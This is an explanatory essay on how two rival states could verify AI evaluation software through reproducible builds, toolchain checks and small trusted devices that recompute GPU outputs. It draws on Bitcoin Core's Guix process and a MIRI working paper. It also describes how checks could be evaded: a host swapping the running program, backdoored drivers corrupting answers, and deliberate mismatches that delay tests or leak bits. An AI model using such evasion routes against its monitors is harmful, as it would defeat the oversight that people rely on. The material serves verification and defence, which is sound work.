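When builders' results differ, the developers look for the cause. A change by achow101 (2021), in *guix*, lets the comparison script take one builder's list as the standard, so that a builder who differs from everyone else stands out. In July 2025, the Windows versions built on Intel-type and ARM machines differed by a single instruction. One possible cause was a recent code change, but achow101 objected in Bitcoin Core's *guix* (2025) that it hadn't touched the function where the difference appeared. Within about two days, achow101 (2025), in *Resolve guix non-determinism with emplace_back instead of push_back*, had traced the difference to one line. Using a slightly different C++ command to add an item to a list "somehow"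 removed it.

That is good enough for builders who want their builds to match, but A and B should keep looking for the reason, because one changed instruction made the tally of dangerous answers count down instead of up.

### The procedure

A and B could adapt this method to their evaluation software as follows:

1. They freeze the source. Reviewers from both states read it, then sign a list with the hash of every source file and tool that goes into the build, along with every setting.
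2. Each state builds the software in its own country, on its own disconnected machines and from its own copies of everything on the list.
3. Each state sends the other a sealed record of its hashes. They open the records only after both have arrived.
4. If any hash differs, nobody installs the software until the two states have investigated.
5. If all the hashes match, they write the files to write-once discs and load them onto the test machine with both teams watching.
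6. They repeat all of this for every update, however small.

Bitcoin Core's builders publish their hashes openly, so someone who signs late could copy them without building anything. A and B can prevent this by first exchanging seals:

seal = hash(state's name + secret random number + list of file hashes)

B can't work out A's results from the seal because it doesn't know the random number. A can't change its results later because they would no longer match the seal. Including the name prevents B from sending back A's seal as its own and then copying whatever A reveals.

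State A relies on its own build anyway, but the seals help a third country see that neither state waited to copy the other. They also help if the results differ, because each state has already committed itself to a particular file.

The computing should take days, since bootstrapping GCC takes hours and bootstrapping Rust takes a day or two. The first review of the source will take far longer, probably many months.

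### The argument

If the hashes match, A can argue as follows:

1. The review covered all the source code.
2. The build is reproducible.
3. The toolchain carries no hidden code.
4. The file that A checked is the file that runs.
5. A has either checked the layers beneath it in the same way or doesn't need to trust them.

Therefore, the software that runs during the test does only what the reviewed source describes. B can make the same argument, so neither state has to rely on the other's claims.

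Small doubts about each premise add up. If A were 95% sure of each one, and the doubts were independent, it would be only 77% sure that all five are true.

### Premise 1: the review covered all the source

One objection is that nobody can read this much code carefully. Linux alone has millions of lines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, notes that people have found over 1,000 security flaws in Linux in recent years, despite decades of expert scrutiny.

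A and B can at least keep unlisted files out of the build, because the build machines are offline and contain only what is on the signed list. An attack like the one on xz would then have to use a file the reviewers had received, though they might still not understand it.

The best remedy is to give reviewers less code to read. Bitcoin Core's developers have removed two outside libraries, OpenSSL and MiniUPnP, and Bitcoin Magazine reports that they are phasing out two more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests an operating system made only for verification, without most drivers and graphical features. It could run under a small hypervisor, a program that keeps virtual machines apart. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code that an attacker could target.

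AI models could also help search the code for flaws. Each state should use its own model, since the other could have trained its model to overlook a particular backdoor.

For the open-source layers, this is still the weakest premise, because no rebuild can reveal a flaw that both teams of reviewers missed.

### Premise 2: the build is reproducible

Nobody seems to have published a bit-for-bit match for the GPU version of PyTorch, and NVIDIA's compiler has produced output with different hashes from the same four-line file. A and B might therefore spend months removing differences before they get their first match.

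If the build isn't reproducible, the hashes differ and A knows it has a problem. This failure would be expensive, but it wouldn't deceive either state. The other four premises can fail without anyone noticing.

A and B will have to work to keep their build reproducible after the first match. Bitcoin Magazine points out that developers must keep adjusting a reproducible build as operating systems, compilers and processors change. In Bitcoin Core's *Linux and macOS builds are not cross-arch reproducible with powerpc64le build arch*, someone who built version 28.0 on a PowerPC computer reported that the Linux and Mac files differed from the official ones. The Linux files for version 27.1 had matched on the same type of machine.

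A and B could avoid such differences by agreeing to use one type of processor for all builds. But then a hidden flaw in that processor could affect both builds in the same way. It would be better to use one type for the official comparison and let each state repeat the build privately on other types.

### Premise 3: the toolchain carries no hidden code

Bitcoin Core's builders all get the same toolchain from Guix, so having many builders doesn't protect against a corrupted compiler. Guix's small bootstrap seed offers some protection, but Bitcoin Magazine overstates the case when it calls reproducible builds "the antidote" to Thompson's attack.

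A and B would have to check the compiler separately, by bootstrapping it and then applying diverse double-compiling with second compilers that they keep secret from each other.

Two different build systems can be made to produce the same file. In May 2026, 0xB10C used Nix to build the main Linux program of Bitcoin Core 31.0 and got a file identical to the official one, which others had built with Guix (*Matching Hashes*, 2026). The work took three years as a side project. Such a match is more informative than another Guix build if the two systems also built their compilers from different seeds, because a backdoor from one seed would probably have changed only one of the files.

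None of this works for NVIDIA's closed compiler, ptxas. The premise is therefore reasonable for CPU software but not for GPU code, unless NVIDIA shows both states the source or the states use other hardware.

### Premise 4: the checked file is what runs

B could start a different program after A's inspectors check the disc. For a test that lasts a few days, the inspectors can leave B little chance to do this by choosing the server at random, watching technicians load the software by hand, and staying until the test ends.

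Tests that run for months need more automated checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to confirm that approved firmware stays in place. Inspectors could send queries at random times and require a very fast reply, use a hardware counter that records any period without the approved firmware, or install sensors such as electricity meters to confirm that the machine has been running continuously. For each method, A needs separate reasons to trust the equipment involved.

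A may also not be allowed to see some of B's code for running its model, so A can't calculate the expected measurement by itself. The working paper suggests that the two states could produce it together by simulating a correct start-up inside protected hardware. But it warns that such hardware is secure only if the inspecting party has already checked it by other means, so A would have to do that before relying on the measurement.

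### Premise 5: covering every layer

The layers beneath the evaluation software include GPU drivers, firmware and chips, most of which are closed. A and B can either try to check all of them or arrange the test so that they don't have to.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes the first approach. For each layer, it lists how someone could disclose the design, confirm that the disclosed design is authentic, test it for flaws and repair them. The options for disclosure and testing are the same throughout. Manufacturers could publish their designs, use open-source parts or disclose their secrets under protection, or the inspecting party could use a designer and factory that it trusts. Testers could attack the design, run standard test cases or use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that it behaves as specified. The other options differ:

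| Layer | How to confirm that the design is authentic | How to deal with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting party's software, operating system, hypervisor | Secure boot, secure compiler | Install a patch or revoke a signing key |
| Firmware | The methods for both software and hardware | The methods for either |
| Hardware | Take apart and scan a random sample of chips, or oversee their manufacture | Stop using the hardware, revoke a key or rely on other forms of verification |

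The working paper marks some options as technically ambitious, such as scanning chips and formal verification, but not "secure compiler", although two rivals would find it very hard to agree on one. It doesn't specify what would make a compiler secure. A later passage, about checking which GPU programs a data centre has run, discusses assuming a "mutually trusted compiler" but doesn't describe one either. The paper cites Thompson only to explain how malicious firmware could misreport itself.

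Bootstrapping and diverse double-compiling could fill this gap, but only for compilers whose source both states can see.

Hardware is also hard to check by repeating the build. Engineers write a chip's design as code, which software turns into a physical layout. Repeating this step to check the layout may give a different result each time, and doing so for one modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The paper therefore suggests inspecting chips with microscopes. Inspectors could speed up the scanning by dividing the layers among several copies of the chip, but they would destroy the copies and need a lot of expensive equipment.

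The table lists what A would need before it could trust B's machines completely. It also suggests that A shouldn't count on having that trust soon, because trust in the firmware and hardware depends on the ambitious options. The paper adds that these measures matter most when the host operates hardware from suppliers that the inspecting party doesn't trust. An inspecting party that uses its own hardware could buy it from a trusted supplier and compare results from several different devices.

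### Untrusted GPUs with small trusted checkers

The second approach comes from MIRI. Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends that researchers largely give up trying to make processors that two rival states can both trust. Each state would instead trust only its own small device and use it to check the work of faster machines that nobody trusts.

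Suppose A wants to know whether B's model really gave a certain answer. The check would work like this:

1. A's small device confirms that both states have signed the code for the check.
2. It sends the question, and whatever else the calculation needs, to a GPU. It doesn't send the answer that B reported.
3. The GPU calculates the answer again.
4. The small device compares the two answers.

A corrupted GPU that knew B's answer could simply repeat it. Without the answer, it has to do the calculation.

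In the full design, at least three such systems do this side by side in B's building. A trusts one, B trusts another and a third party trusts a third. The systems use separately sourced parts and receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the room unless they all agree. A splitter in the optical cable gives B a copy of everything that A's system sends out. The splitter can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, so both states can inspect it with a microscope.

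Cankaya designed this to monitor data centres over long periods. Devices on the network would hash all the traffic, B would keep the contents, and A would later choose random samples to recalculate. If a fraction p of the results is false and A checks n of them, its chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, A has a 95% chance of catching B if 1% of the results are false. If 0.1% are false, A needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers don't depend on the size of the data centre. A and B could use the same method for a single test by recalculating a sample of the model's answers.

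Comparing answers instead of files would remove a large part of the build problem, because A and B would no longer need identical copies of PyTorch. Using different software would even be an advantage, since Cankaya warns that systems sharing too much code may share a weakness. A could write and compile its own inference program and never show B the binary, as long as the program's answers exactly matched B's. A also wouldn't need the source of ptxas or the GPU driver, provided another system could expose what they did.

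Withholding B's answer prevents a GPU from copying it, but the GPU can still make the same mistake. If hidden code in NVIDIA's driver corrupts answers about virology, it can corrupt them in the original test and in every recalculation that uses the same driver. At least one of the three systems should therefore run on quite different hardware, such as an AMD GPU or ordinary CPUs.

Different hardware usually rounds numbers differently, so results would differ even if nobody cheated. Cankaya's solution imitates the exact order in which the original GPU added its numbers. Software has done this for a small model with four billion weights, but it was a proof of concept and not built for speed. The method also requires B to record the type of GPU, how it divided the work, how many requests it processed together, and the exact versions of PyTorch, CUDA and any special GPU code. A and B would still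 need the frozen list of versions, but mainly to repeat calculations.

Each state must also be able to trust its own small device. Under Cankaya's rule, A shouldn't trust any foreign-made chip, or any foreign-made software that can't be formally verified. A would have to build the device's software with a compiler that it had checked, so bootstrapping and diverse double-compiling remain useful, but the job is far smaller. Cankaya cites a prototype of a similar checking device whose circuit description was only 3,543 lines long.

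Finally, the two states have to know what they are signing. If the code for the check is a compiled program, each state must confirm before signing that the program was built from the reviewed source, and the joint build is a way to do that.

Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. Nobody has yet built the complete system and tested it against attacks. Even so, the design looks like a better way to handle the GPU than waiting for NVIDIA to publish everything. A and B could use the joint build for the small programs that choose questions, compare answers and count results, and recalculation for the model.

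### False alarms and delay

Most mismatches will have innocent causes. *guix* (willcl-ark, 2025) describes an example from Bitcoin Core. SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting that normally helps builds match, could change the hashes of the signed files if it was set on a builder's own computer, and the fix was to add a warning message.

Suppose one in four updates produces an innocent mismatch, and B tampers with one update in a hundred, which always causes a mismatch. Then only about 4% of mismatches come from tampering, and A would be foolish to accuse B every time one appeared. If the two states reduced innocent mismatches to one update in a hundred, about half of all mismatches would come from tampering. They should therefore practise on harmless software before the agreement takes effect, to reduce innocent mismatches and make any later mismatch stronger evidence of tampering.

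Cankaya describes the danger on both sides. If A treats every technical fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. If B can always blame a fault, it has less reason to fear discovery. Cankaya wants the states to agree beforehand on a series of steps that reveal more and more until they know whether the cause was error or malice, but leaves open what the investigation would consist of. For a software build, it might look like this, with invented time limits:

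| Days | What A and B do | What they may find |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Each repeats its build on another of its own machines | A wrong setting or a result that varies by chance |
| 4–10 | They exchange the differing files and look for the step that caused the difference | A timestamp, a different tool or an added instruction |
| 11–20 | Both teams build the software together on newly bought computers | A fault or hidden code in one state's own machines |
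| From 21 | They remove the part that differs or go back to the last version that matched | Whether they can do without it |

The second stage is mostly ordinary debugging. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducibility Troubleshooting* recommends rebuilding only the affected files and temporarily removing source code until the difference disappears. A small example that still shows the difference is also much easier for two teams that distrust each other to discuss than all of PyTorch.

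B might cause a mismatch on purpose to delay a test. The seals make this harder, because B has to hand over a file with the hash it reported, and it won't have one if it made up the hash. B could still alter one byte and blame a faulty machine. The joint build on new computers should then give A's result, so B would have gained about three weeks, using an excuse that won't work many times.

Honest delays will happen too. In April 2026, achow101 (2026), in *[31.x] Fix guix build and rc4*, had to restore missing parts of Guix before Bitcoin Core 31.0 could be built, and the developers prepared a fourth trial version. While A and B investigate an update, they should keep using the last version for which their builds matched, so that neither can stop a test merely by disputing new software. But B could use this rule to keep an old version in use because it has a flaw that benefits B, so A should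 be able to postpone a test if it has a specific reason to distrust that version.

Mismatches during the test itself can leak secrets. In Cankaya's design, A's device could send A a signal by failing deliberately, and each failure would reveal one bit. B would want the test to stop after a set number of failures.

### Urgent patches

Sometimes the two states will need to fix a security flaw quickly. Software developers often hide the reason for such a fix so that attackers can't exploit the flaw against people who haven't updated. According to Bitcoin Core's *31.0 Release Notes*, the developers would wait another two weeks before giving details of a fairly serious flaw they had fixed two major versions earlier.

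This is much more awkward between rivals. If A finds a flaw in Linux and explains it to B, B could use it to attack A's other computers. If A keeps the reason secret, B has to accept an unexplained change from a state it doesn't trust. B's experts would probably work out the flaw from the patch anyway.

The test machine is easier to protect than a computer on the internet. It is disconnected and both teams are watching it, so many flaws will be harmless there. If a flaw does affect the test, A and B can postpone testing for a few weeks while they review the patch and build it twice. They should never install a patch before checking it. Similarly, Bitcoin Core has no automatic updates because whoever controlled them could send malicious code to every user.

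Continuous monitoring can't always wait weeks for a patch, so A and B could agree beforehand that an emergency patch may only switch off or delete a feature. Reviewers can read such a change in a day, and it is much harder to hide a backdoor in a deletion, though deleting a safety check could still create one. If even a day is too slow, A and B should disconnect the affected machine and record the gap in monitoring.
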